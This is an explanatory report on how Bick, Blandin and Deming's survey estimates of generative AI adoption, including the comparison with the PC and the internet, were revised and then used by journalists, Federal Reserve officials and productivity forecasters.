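# How Adam Blandin's Evidence on Generative AI Adoption Was Received and Used in Policy and Forecasting

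## What did the survey measure, and what did it claim about speed?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Pollsters soon asked Americans about ChatGPT, but economists still knew little about how many people used generative AI of any kind, how often, or whether they used it for work. In September 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) estimated in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 39 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 used it, and wrote that it had spread faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet. The comparison was widely repeated, and their project page lists Reuters, *The Economist*, the Congressional Budget Office and a speech by Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook among those that cited the paper.

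Adam Blandin is an assistant professor of economics at Vanderbilt University, Alexander Bick advises on economic policy at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and David Deming is an economist at Harvard. The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of working-age adults that began in April 2020 and was partly funded by the Walmart Foundation. According to *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to give quick estimates of the labor market during the pandemic. It also let the researchers ask about topics the government's own survey leaves out, such as work from home at first and, from 2024, also generative AI.

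### The sample and the questions

Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, runs the RPS on a panel of about 15 million people who have signed up to answer surveys for pay. In August 2024 the economists paid $6.90 per completed survey, which took roughly ten minutes, and the respondent received between 30 and 50 percent of that fee. They collected 2,551 responses in a June pilot, 5,014 in August and 5,329 in November.

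The sample is described as "nationally representative" on the basis of quotas and weighting, not random sampling. Qualtrics sent invitations to fill quotas for sex, age, race, education, income, region and a few other traits. The economists then weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey and the source of the official unemployment rate. They used raking, which adjusts each respondent's weight repeatedly until the weighted sample has the same proportions as the CPS on every chosen trait. The RPS copies the CPS questions on jobs and demographics, often word for word, so that "employed" or "unemployed" means the same thing in both.

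The raw sample was fairly representative, but people aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7 percent of it, against 15.0 percent in the CPS, and the unemployed made up 8.0 percent, against 3.2 percent. It also had too many managers, who use generative AI more than most. Weighting corrects these differences by construction. It can't correct for a trait that neither survey records, and people who answer online surveys for money may also be quicker to try new software. Bick and colleagues name this as their key potential concern, and they have compared their results with other surveys to check for it.

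The generative AI questions opened with a short definition that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Respondents then said whether they had heard of generative AI before. In the pooled August and November data, 25.5 percent answered no, skipped the questions that followed, and were counted as non-users. Because of this filter, the authors later revised their headline number. Everyone else who had a job was then asked the central yes-or-no question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A separate question covered use outside the job. Anyone who answered yes to either counted as an adopter, however little they used it, and then answered further questions about days and minutes of use, products, tasks and time saved.

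Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the team reused the wording and order of the CPS questions so that it could compare generative AI directly with earlier technologies. The CPS began asking workers "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" in October 1984 and repeated the question in several later years, dropping "directly" from 2001. The two surveys' questions match closely for work but less closely elsewhere, because the CPS asked about computers "at home" while the RPS asks about generative AI outside the job. The authors chose the broader wording because many people now work at home and many use these tools on mobile devices.

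In February 2025 Bick and colleagues published a revision that pooled the August and November waves. These are its main results, in percent:

| | Any use | Every day last week | Some days last week | Not last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (all adults 18–64) | 39.6 | 9.2 | 23.1 | 7.3 |
| For work (employed adults) | 26.5 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| Outside work (all adults 18–64) | 33.7 | 5.2 | 21.9 | 6.6 |

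For work, "every day" means every workday. (The running text of the revision gives 35.5 percent for use outside work, apparently by mistake, since that figure belongs to a second survey the authors ran as a check.) Nearly one in five adopters had not used generative AI in the week before the survey. Three in four workers did not use it for their jobs at all, and only one in eleven used it every workday. The 39.6 percent is a fairly generous count of people who say they use generative AI, though none of this makes it wrong.

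### The comparison with the PC and the internet

To compare technologies from different decades, the authors count the years since what they call each technology's first mass-market product. For the PC, they count from the IBM PC, which went on sale in August 1981. For the internet, they count from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its backbone network and commercial traffic could move without restriction. For generative AI, they count from the release of ChatGPT, which puts the late-2024 surveys at year two.

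After two years, 39.6 percent of adults used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20 percent in its second year, and PCs were at 20 percent in their third, the earliest year with CPS data. A chart in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a blog post published alongside the first version of the paper, shows that the internet took about five years to reach generative AI's two-year level and the PC took about twelve.

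The early internet figures call for some caution because they come from a different source. The CPS did not ask about internet use until 2001, six years after the starting date used for the internet in this comparison. For earlier years, the authors use figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that estimates access from subscriber counts and covers people of all ages. Including children and retirees probably lowers the early internet figure a little, but this seems unlikely to account for a 20-point gap, and the two internet series agree well where they overlap.

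The PC comparison separates use at work from use elsewhere. At work, 27 percent of employed adults used generative AI after two years, and 25 percent used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent and 5 percent. Almost all of generative AI's lead over the PC therefore comes from use outside work. At work the two technologies were about level, with generative AI perhaps a year ahead. The internet data have no such split, so they don't show whether early users were online at work or at home.

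Computers and generative AI also reached much the same kinds of workers first. Among people without a college degree, 20 percent used a computer at work in 1984 and 18 percent used generative AI in 2024. Among those with a graduate degree, the figures were 42 and 41 percent. Women, however, led men in computer use by eight percentage points, largely because so many secretaries and clerks were women, while men lead in generative AI use by nearly six. Computer use also varied more by occupation. In 1984, more than half of workers used a computer in three of the twelve occupation groups, and fewer than a tenth did in two. Generative AI use was between 15 and 50 percent in every group.

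The comparison depends heavily on the start dates, which Bick and colleagues disclose they chose partly by asking ChatGPT when the first mass-market product of each kind appeared. This is an odd method, but there are independent reasons for each date. The IBM PC, released in 1981, was the first computer to sell more than a million units, and Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, went public in 1995. Bick and colleagues point out that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977. Starting from that year would put the PC's 25 percent figure for 1984 at year seven and make its adoption look even slower, so choosing 1981 works against their own claim.

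The 1984 wording skews the comparison in the same direction. It asked about "a computer", not a personal computer, so a bank clerk at a mainframe terminal could truthfully say yes, and some of that 25 percent reflects computer use unrelated to the IBM PC.

The claim would be weaker if generative AI were given an earlier start date. If it were dated from two years before ChatGPT, work use would be 27 percent after four years, and the PC, at 25 percent after three, would have spread at least as fast. Generative AI would still have a clear lead outside work. The result at work is a near tie based on one measurement for each technology, taken at slightly different ages, so a modest change in the start date could change which one is ahead.

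Cost is a bigger problem for the comparison, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge. PCs were expensive in the early 1980s, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but ChatGPT has a free version that runs on devices people already own. A worker who used a computer in 1984 usually had an employer who had decided it was worth the money, whereas a worker who uses ChatGPT may just be trying it. Bick and colleagues write that similar adoption rates at work therefore don't imply similar benefits, though they add that the low cost may also help generative AI spread faster. The comparison also leaves out how much people used each technology, because the CPS didn't ask in 1984 how often they used their computers.

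### How the claim changed between versions

The St. Louis Fed has posted five versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* as a working paper: the original of September 20, 2024, and revisions in January, February, June and October 2025. The journal *Management Science* published the article in 2026. The title never changed. The abstract did:

| Version | Adults using generative AI | Speed of adoption |
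|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 39% (August 2024 only) | Faster than the PC and the internet; work not treated separately |
| February 2025 | Nearly 40% (late 2024) | At work, as fast as the PC; overall, faster than both |
| June 2025 | Nearly 40% (late 2024) | Same as February |
| October 2025 | 45% (late 2024) | Same as February |
| *Management Science*, 2026 | 45% (late 2024) | At work, faster than the PC; overall, faster than both by a wider margin |

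The results did not reverse between September 2024 and February 2025, although the first change looks like a retreat. In the body of the original paper, but not in its abstract, Bick and colleagues had already described adoption at work as similar for the two technologies, with 28 percent using generative AI after two years and 25 percent using PCs after three. Anyone who read only the first abstract would reasonably have thought "faster" applied to adoption at work as well as at home. Adding the November wave then lowered the generative AI figure for work to 26.5 percent.

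The jump from nearly 40 to 45 percent is stranger, since both numbers describe the same months and almost exactly the same respondents. It comes from the filter question, which asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI and let only those who said yes go on to the question about use. In August 2025, Bick and colleagues ran an experiment on question order, described in the online appendix to the journal article. They randomly assigned one group to the original sequence and asked the other directly about use. Those in the second group who said no then gave a reason, and one option was that they had never heard of generative AI. The share who had heard of it was 79.6 percent in the first group and 88.4 percent in the second.

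Among people who had heard of generative AI, about the same share in each group used it. The adoption rate equals the share of people who have heard of it multiplied by the share of those people who use it. If the second share is the same in both groups, the old question order understates adoption by the ratio of the first shares, 88.4 to 79.6, or about 1.11. Multiplying the old 39.6 percent by 1.11 gives 44 percent, close to the published 45. The authors' own adjustment is finer, and reweights users and non-users by sex, age, education and employment. They suspect that some respondents said they hadn't heard of generative AI because they guessed, correctly, that this would get them out of more questions.

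Applying a correction measured in August 2025 to surveys from 2024 assumes that the same share of people dodged the question a year earlier. The authors support this by noting that the share claiming to have heard of generative AI was almost identical in August 2024, at 79.4 percent, and showed no trend in between. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because more people had probably heard of generative AI by 2025 than in 2024. If so, a flat share of yes answers would mean that dodging had grown, and the correction would be too large for 2024. The 74.5 percent that the authors reported in February 2025 for the two 2024 waves together is also hard to reconcile with a steady share near 79 percent. The true figure for late 2024 may be between 40 and 45 percent.

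The new question order does make the historical comparison closer, because the 1984 questions about computers also began by asking about use.

The correction matters most for the claim about speed of adoption at work. The revised work figures are 33.3 percent for August 2024 and 31.0 percent for November, the same figures that Bick, Blandin and Deming supply in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, through the St. Louis Fed's public database. They average about 32 percent, which is seven points above the PC's 25 percent, up from a gap of less than two points before the correction. If one accepts the correction, this gap is enough to justify "faster" in the published abstract. The October 2025 working paper already used the higher adoption rate of 45 percent but kept the older, more cautious wording about work, so the two versions report the same overall rate but differ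 on whether generative AI was adopted faster than the PC at work or only as fast.

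## How did the press and the Federal Reserve use the finding?

Most people first encountered the finding as worded in the September 2024 abstract, where Bick and colleagues wrote that historical data "suggest" generative AI had spread faster than the PC and the internet. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract without comment. Other outlets paraphrased the claim and usually dropped "suggest".

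### The first reports

CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, gave one of the more careful accounts. It reported that generative AI had reached 39.5 percent adoption after two years, "nearly double" the internet's rate at the same age, and it correctly gave the PC's rate as a three-year figure. It also noted that the authors called their estimate of the effect on productivity "highly speculative". But it misreported one result, writing that 24 percent of workers use generative AI "at least once each week". The survey found that 24 percent had used it at least once in the week before they answered, which would include people who don't use it every week.

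The article's framing is a bigger problem than that slip. CFO Dive opened with the spread of generative AI through the workplace and the 28 percent of workers who used it on the job, then compared a different figure, 39.5 percent, with adoption of the PC and the internet. That figure includes people who used generative AI only at home, and CFO Dive left out the paper's figure for computers at work, 25 percent. A finance chief could easily have concluded that employees were taking up generative AI about twice as fast as they had taken up computers, when the two rates were close.

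Mi3, an Australian trade publication for marketers, put that conclusion in the headline of *Gen AI adoption blowing previous tech uptake out of the water* (2024) and added that generative AI was "running twice as fast" as the internet and personal computing. The story ran in a news feed that Mi3 describes as an AI project overseen by editors and runs in partnership with Salesforce, which sells generative AI products to businesses. It reported 20 percent adoption for both older technologies "after similar time frames", which omits the PC's extra year and makes its adoption look slightly faster than it was. For productivity, the story reported only the top of the study's range.

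"Twice as fast" also describes a difference in level as a difference in speed. Generative AI had about twice as many users as the internet had at the same age, but speed depends on how long each technology took to reach the same level. By that measure, the St. Louis Fed's own chart shows that generative AI spread two and a half times as fast as the internet and six times as fast as the PC. At work it was hardly faster at all. The headline therefore understated the speed of overall adoption and overstated it at work. Blandin and his coauthors now publish their own multiple for use at work on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the website that carries their survey results. As of August 2026 it was "3x", which is at least a measure of speed because it is based on the time each technology took to reach about 44 percent of workers.

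The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* drew on an interview with Deming, who supplied context that the trade reports lacked. He offered what he called "informed speculation" that generative AI spread quickly because people already had computers and internet connections. He also said that few companies had formally built it into their operations, and that much of the use came from people who like to tinker. Both remarks make the comparison less dramatic. If generative AI spread quickly because the PC and the internet had come first, its speed is weaker evidence of how important it will be.

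Deming went well beyond the survey when the Gazette asked whether executives should act on the results. He answered "most definitely yes", and asked readers to imagine telling people in 1984 that everyone would have a PC within twenty years. He said generative AI looked likely to be "on that scale", and that the people who found the best use for it would profit greatly. He may well be right, but the survey counted users and asked what they did, and it had no data on profits. Many products attract users quickly without changing the economy.

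Bick and colleagues' project page lists 24 press and policy citations up to about mid-2025. Roughly half come from business news, including three from *Barron's* and two each from Bloomberg and *Forbes*.

### The coverage of September 2026

Two years later, reporters were citing the same team to argue that claims about AI were exaggerated. In *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The New Republic*, Potts (2026) wrote that research at the St. Louis Fed had found a reality that "doesn’t match the industry’s puffery", but added "For now." The headline refers to robots and the photograph shows a machine that maps sidewalks, but the team's surveys ask only about generative AI.

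The message could change without any change in the data. According to the tracker, 40.5 percent of employed people used generative AI at work in August 2026, but that use accounted for only 5.3 percent of all work hours. A writer can quote the first number to show that AI is spreading fast, or the second to show that it hasn't transformed work. Neither number shows that jobs are safe, because both measure use of the tools, and an employer could still decide to hire fewer people to do the work.

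Evidence on employment itself would be better support, and some of it comes from the same researchers. *The Bottom Rung*, a Policy Gradients commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cites a 2026 paper in which Bick and co-authors examined adoption in the United States and Europe and found that it had not reduced employment, at least so far. This directly tests the question in Potts's headline, although a result for total employment could hide losses among particular groups of workers.

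Axios used the team's work in "AI agents have a normal-people problem" (September 30, 2026), an article the team lists among its media coverage. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. *The AI Industry Has a Major Problem* (Tangermann, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, summarized Axios as arguing that ordinary people have to rearrange their private lives around products like Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Tangermann added that users have to trust an agent with their email accounts and credit card details. But Muse had just overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, with more than 3.4 million downloads, so the doubt was whether people would keep using it.

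The adoption rate can't settle that doubt because it counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a person who lets an agent do the shopping. The first reports in 2024 didn't address this difference, but by 2026 it had become the main subject of coverage.

### The Federal Reserve speeches

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional banks, including the one in St. Louis where Bick works. Its officials have reason to follow AI adoption because Congress has asked them to keep employment high and prices stable, and AI could affect both.

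Governor Lisa Cook was the first to use the finding. In her speech *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity* (Cook, 2024), given in Atlanta on October 1, 2024, she said people were adopting generative AI faster than they had adopted the internet and PCs at a comparable point. Her source was the St. Louis Fed's blog post, published eight days earlier, and the link in her footnote is tagged as coming from a Twitter post. The speech gave no adoption rate and, like the first abstract, did not separate use at work from use at home.

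Cook cited the finding just after noting that only 5.5 percent of US firms used AI in August 2024, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). "Other surveys find wider adoption", she continued, with the St. Louis study as her example. But the two surveys measure different things. The BTOS asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks, while the St. Louis study asks whether a person uses generative AI at all, including at home. A firm can therefore truthfully answer no even if some of its staff answer yes. A comparison of adoption speeds also doesn't show that adoption is wide. The share of workers who used generative AI on the job, 28 percent, would have supported her point better.

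The speech was otherwise cautious. Cook expected productivity to accelerate but said there was "substantial uncertainty" about the forecast and that firms would need time and money to adapt the technology to their own work. Next to the survey results, CFO Dive quoted her description of AI as a likely general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions. Readers would have seen two authorities agreeing, without knowing that Cook was partly relying on the same survey.

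Cook's next account was more accurate. In *AI*, a July 2025 speech to economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Cook (2025) reported that generative AI had spread faster than the PC outside work and at a similar pace in the workplace, which matches the paper's revised wording. She named all three authors and described their work as a "timely indicator" from a repeated survey. The only error is an extra digit in the working paper's number in the footnote.

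In the same speech, Cook gave three reasons why AI adoption was not more widespread, drawing partly on the Fed's own experience. Staff need training in a technology unlike earlier ones, large organizations learn slowly through experiment, and it can be rational to wait while the tools change quickly, since some prompting methods that worked well with older models had already become unnecessary. All three reasons apply to organizations, which may help explain why generative AI's lead over the PC was so much larger at home than at work.

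Governor Michael Barr made the strongest claim about speed and the most mistakes. On February 17, 2026, he called adoption by individuals and businesses "very fast by historical standards" in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). As evidence he cited the paper's finding that generative AI had spread at work as fast as computers did "after the release of the IBM PC in 1984". The IBM PC came out in 1981, and 1984 is the year of the first CPS survey on computer use. The error matters because if the PC had appeared in 1984, a quarter of workers would have been using computers in its first year, and generative AI would have spread more slowly than computers did. His footnote also misspells Bick as "Brick".

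Even with the right date, the evidence doesn't quite fit the claim. Adoption at work that only matches the PC's is not obviously "very fast", and Barr left out the overall comparison, in which generative AI was clearly ahead. The paper is also based on a survey of people, so it can't show how quickly businesses adopted generative AI. Barr had other sources for that. In the BTOS, 17 percent of firms used AI in December 2025, including about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. A survey of mostly large firms by the consultancy McKinsey found that 79 percent used generative AI in 2025, up from 33 percent in 2023.

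Barr then said that the depth of adoption "remains unclear". Most firms in the McKinsey survey were still experimenting, and some firms had abandoned their trials. He did not mention the estimates of depth in the paper he had just cited. By June 2025 its abstract reported that generative AI assisted between 1 and 5 percent of all work hours and saved workers time equal to 1.4 percent of total work hours. These figures would have shown that a high adoption rate can go with light use, though not whether firms had reorganized around AI, which was his main concern.

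Barr set out three scenarios for what comes next:

- **Gradual adoption:** AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, "perhaps diffusing a bit faster". Productivity grows strongly, some occupations disappear and others emerge, and most workers have time to adjust.
- **Rapid growth:** AI capabilities grow exponentially and adoption is extremely fast. The result is a "jobless boom", in which the economy produces far more but many people can't find work.
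- **Stalled growth:** Progress stops for lack of data, electricity or capital. The main danger moves from the labor market to the financial system, because investors have paid for capacity that too few customers want.

Barr judged that research so far fitted the gradual scenario best, though he did not rule out the others. He reasoned that AI had not yet had a substantial effect on total employment, and that firms seemed to be moving and retraining workers more than laying them off. But he saw signs of harm to young workers in exposed occupations such as software development. The adoption finding played no part in this judgment, and could hardly have done so, because a high adoption rate is compatible with all three of his scenarios. His gradual scenario allows for faster diffusion than in the past, and he said that AI might end up widely adopted even if progress stalled, as an everyday tool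 like email.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, spoke in San Jose on the same day and relied much less on the team's work. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), Daly said that the humanlike interface of ChatGPT and similar models had encouraged people to try them and made businesses want to use them. A footnote cites the team's November 2025 update, along with McKinsey, for adoption by households and businesses. She gave no figures from the update and did not compare adoption with that of the PC. The survey's adoption figures can't show that the interface was the reason people adopted the technology.

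She argued that "transformations take time" and started counting much earlier than Bick and colleagues, from the first research on neural networks and thinking machines in the 1940s and 1950s. By that count, ChatGPT was nearly 70 years in the making. She compared this with electricity, which took almost a century to go from Michael Faraday's experiments to higher productivity growth. Both starting points are reasonable, since people can take up a finished product quickly even when the underlying invention takes a long time to change the economy.

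### Whose finding it is, and whether it affected interest rates

Cook in her first speech and Barr in his credited the result to the St. Louis Fed, as did Potts. CFO Dive and Mi3 credited the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit that also circulated the paper. But the paper represents only the views of its authors, two of whom work at universities. The tracker carries a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the St. Louis Fed, the Federal Reserve System or the Board of Governors. When a governor cites "a 2024 St. Louis Fed paper", listeners may take its finding for an official statistic like those of the Census Bureau. Cook avoided this in her second speech by naming the authors.

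None of the four speeches uses the finding to support a view on interest rates. Cook hoped in 2024 that higher productivity would help hold down inflation, and in 2025 she added that a surge of AI investment could push prices up first. She did not say in either speech what should happen to rates.

Barr wanted to hold rates steady for some time because inflation was still about 3 percent and the job market seemed to be stabilizing. He also argued that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He reasoned that if AI raises productivity for a long time, businesses will want to borrow more to invest, and households may save less because they expect higher wages. Both would raise the interest rate at which the economy is in balance. He had already raised his estimate of that rate modestly because of higher productivity, but he did not attribute that productivity growth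 to generative AI, which he said had so far had "relatively modest penetration".

Daly drew her lesson for monetary policy from the 1990s, when Fed chair Alan Greenspan suspected that computers were raising productivity before the official data showed it, and argued that rates did not need to rise. His evidence came from detailed industry data and conversations with executives, and Daly recommended the same approach for AI. A repeated survey of workers can provide such detail, but she did not use it that way or say where rates should go.

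## What did the finding add to growth forecasts and to the argument over how fast AI spreads?

To turn an adoption rate into a growth forecast, forecasters also need to know how much work people do with generative AI and how much more they produce as a result. Bick and colleagues estimated both in their February 2025 revision, using new questions from the November 2024 survey, and put the potential productivity gain at 1.1 percent. Others cited the survey's low figure for hours of use to argue that AI is spreading slowly.

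### From hours of use to output

Respondents reported how many days they had used generative AI for work in the past week and picked a range for the time they spent on it each day, so the economists could calculate only a lower and an upper bound. For example, someone might have worked 40 hours over five days and used it on several but not all of those days, for between 15 minutes and an hour a day. Their use would range from two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3 percent of their work hours, to four days of an hour, or 10 percent. In November, 21.7 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week, for between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their hours. Because all other workers count as zero, the range for all work hours is 1.3 to 5.4 percent.

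The survey also asked users how many extra hours the same work would have taken that week without generative AI. A third of those who had used it that week said an hour or less, and a fifth said four hours or more. Everyone who used it for work saved an average of 5.4 percent of their hours by these estimates, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4 percent. Heavier users saved more. Workers in computer and mathematical jobs used generative AI for nearly 12 percent of their hours and saved 2.5 percent. Those in personal services, such as cleaning and food preparation, used it for 1.3 percent and saved 0.4 percent.

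To turn saved hours into output, Bick and colleagues used a standard model in which output depends on labor and capital, and a worker's wage reflects how much an hour of that person's work contributes:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\sum_i s_i w_i}{\sum_i \ell_i w_i}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $s_i$ is the number of hours worker $i$ saves, $\ell_i$ is the number they work, $w_i$ is their wage, and $1-\alpha$ is labor's share of production costs. People who use generative AI earn more than average, so weighting by wages raises the savings from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. The model holds capital, such as buildings and machines, fixed, so 1.9 percent more effective labor raises output by less than 1.9 percent. With a labor share of 0.57, the potential gain in output is 1.1 percent.

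The labor share comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT whose 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is a well-known skeptical forecast. Acemoglu estimated a gain of only 0.7 percent, and the two calculations have the same structure:

| | Bick and colleagues | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected, weighted by wages | 5.7% of hours, from reported use | 4.6% of tasks, from expert assessments |
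| Productivity gain on that work | 33% | 27% |
| Labor share | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Overall productivity gain | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Timing | At late-2024 levels of use | Over ten years |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the fourth. The totals are close, but the timing is very different. If the survey is accurate, American workers passed a prominent skeptic's ten-year forecast within two years of ChatGPT's release.

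The 33 percent figure is uncertain because the economists calculated it indirectly. They divided the 1.9 percent by the share of hours people spent using generative AI, and for that share they used the midpoint of a wide range. If the wage-weighted range is as wide in proportion as the unweighted one, the gain per hour of use could be between about 20 and 85 percent. The economists note that 33 percent is close to the 27 percent average from several randomized experiments, but the range is so wide that this is weak confirmation. The 5.7 percent share is also surprisingly high, since it exceeds the top of the unweighted range.

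A bigger assumption is that workers use the time they save to produce more. Bick and colleagues call the gain "potential" because people who finish early without their employer's knowledge "may take their time savings as on-the-job leisure", which makes them better off but adds nothing to output. Only 5.4 percent of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, so many employers may not have known there was time to reclaim. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a St. Louis Fed blog post on the revision, adds that the gain may not appear in productivity statistics for now.

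Two Washington think tanks cited the survey's results. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025) highlighted that a fifth of recent users saved four hours or more a week, but it misreported the August rate of adoption at work, 28 percent, as the November rate. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cited the survey's headline figure of 39.6 percent as background, alongside a 2025 YouGov poll in which 56 percent of adults said they used AI tools.

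### The case that AI is spreading slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast the survey's headline adoption rate with the hours people spent using AI. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Companies first have to turn new methods into useful products, then people have to learn to use them, and finally organizations have to change how they work. Like Daly, they compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

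The essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses the survey as evidence that adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. It reports that 40 percent of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan's slide deck of the same title, based on the essay, puts these figures under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed".

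The productivity range that Narayanan and Kapoor give comes from the first version of the paper by Bick and colleagues, who multiplied the share of work hours by an assumed 25 percent gain: 0.5 × 0.25 is 0.125, and 3.5 × 0.25 is 0.875. They described the 25 percent as the median of five randomized studies, which they didn't name there but which are probably the five studies of generative AI and productivity cited in their introduction, including experiments with software developers. They warned that results from small studies may not hold across the economy and that the calculation should be treated with caution. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out both the assumption and the warning, which makes a rough calculation look like a finding.

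Their figure for hours was also out of date, because the February revision had raised the range to 1.3 to 5.4 percent two months before the essay appeared. The increase probably reflects better measurement more than heavier use, because the share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week was lower in November than in August. The November survey offered more detailed answer choices, including one for more than four hours of use a day, which 8 percent of users chose. With the same 25 percent gain, the new range implies a productivity increase of about 0.3 to 1.4 points.

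Their main point still holds after the correction, since even at the upper bound people did about 95 percent of their work without generative AI. It's less clear that the productivity gain is small. US labor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year in the late 2010s, so even the old upper bound on the gain from a product less than two years old equals more than half a year of normal growth.

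Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the PC comparison leaves out cost and hours of use, and they think it "quite possible" that generative AI has spread much more slowly than PCs did. They could be right, because a clerk who spent all day at a terminal in 1984 would account for as many hours as dozens of people who each ask a chatbot a few questions. But the 1984 survey has no figures for hours to test this. Hours are also an awkward measure of a tool meant to save time. If a chatbot takes one minute to draft a letter that used to take an hour, it adds only that minute to the total hours of use.

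### The case that AI is spreading fast

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Epoch used historical data on how quickly American households took up technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwaves, and did not rely on Bick and colleagues' survey. Adoption times shortened over the twentieth century, and extending that trend to 2022 suggests that a new technology should take about ten and a half years to reach 30 percent adoption. Epoch estimates that 30 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after about two and a half years.

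Epoch also looked for signs that each person was using AI more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the company was processing 50 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) as eleven months earlier. The number of ChatGPT users had roughly tripled at most, so tokens per user may have risen as much as twentyfold. Epoch acknowledges that longer answers from the models would also raise that number, even if people used AI no differently. In polls, Pew found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people said they interacted with AI, while Gallup found that the share using it at least a few times a week had risen from 11 to 19 percent since 2023.

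Part of Epoch's case is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call a widely shared chart of this comparison misleading, because Instagram was of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write, meaning that a company can offer a tool to hundreds of millions of people without those people making much use of it. They concede that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

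This is a good objection to the two-month comparison, but it doesn't rebut the weekly figures, which count people who were still using ChatGPT more than two years after its release. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as diffusion. Epoch mostly counts users, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to see changes in how people and organizations work. Bick and colleagues' adoption rate would have supported Epoch's argument, but their figure for hours supports Narayanan and Kapoor's.

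Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, report that average weekly hours of use among people who use generative AI for work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, while the number of users grew. The flat hours favor the view that AI spreads slowly, but they could hide growing use among earlier users if new users start with a few minutes a week and pull the average down.

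### Looking for the gains in economic data

If generative AI is already raising output, the effect should eventually appear in official productivity figures. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) looked for it there. Labor productivity grew by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, which left it about 1.9 percentage points above the earlier trend. Many other things changed over those years, and the potential 1.1 percent gain from generative AI would explain only a little over half of the difference even if all of it had reached the statistics.

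Comparing industries is a better test, because a change that affects the whole economy can't by itself explain why some industries did better than others. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the authors found that industries with one percentage point more time savings had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The authors stress that they haven't shown cause and effect.

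The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If workers simply turned saved time into output, one extra point of time savings should add about one point of productivity at most. Firms that reorganized around AI might gain more than the time their workers save, but it seems more likely that industries such as information services, which use generative AI the most, also had other reasons for faster productivity growth. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper by Bick and co-authors on the United States and Europe, again links adoption in an industry to faster productivity growth without establishing that adoption caused it.

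In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

This doesn't necessarily contradict what workers report. Executives could easily miss a gain of 1 percent spread over several years, especially when judging by sales per employee, as this survey asked them to. They would also see no gain if workers kept the saved time for themselves, a possibility Bick and colleagues warned about.

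The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, about twice the potential gain that Bick and colleagues calculated for 2024. Executives know their own firms' plans, but those who have seen no effect so far have little experience to base a forecast on.

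### "Widespread but shallow"

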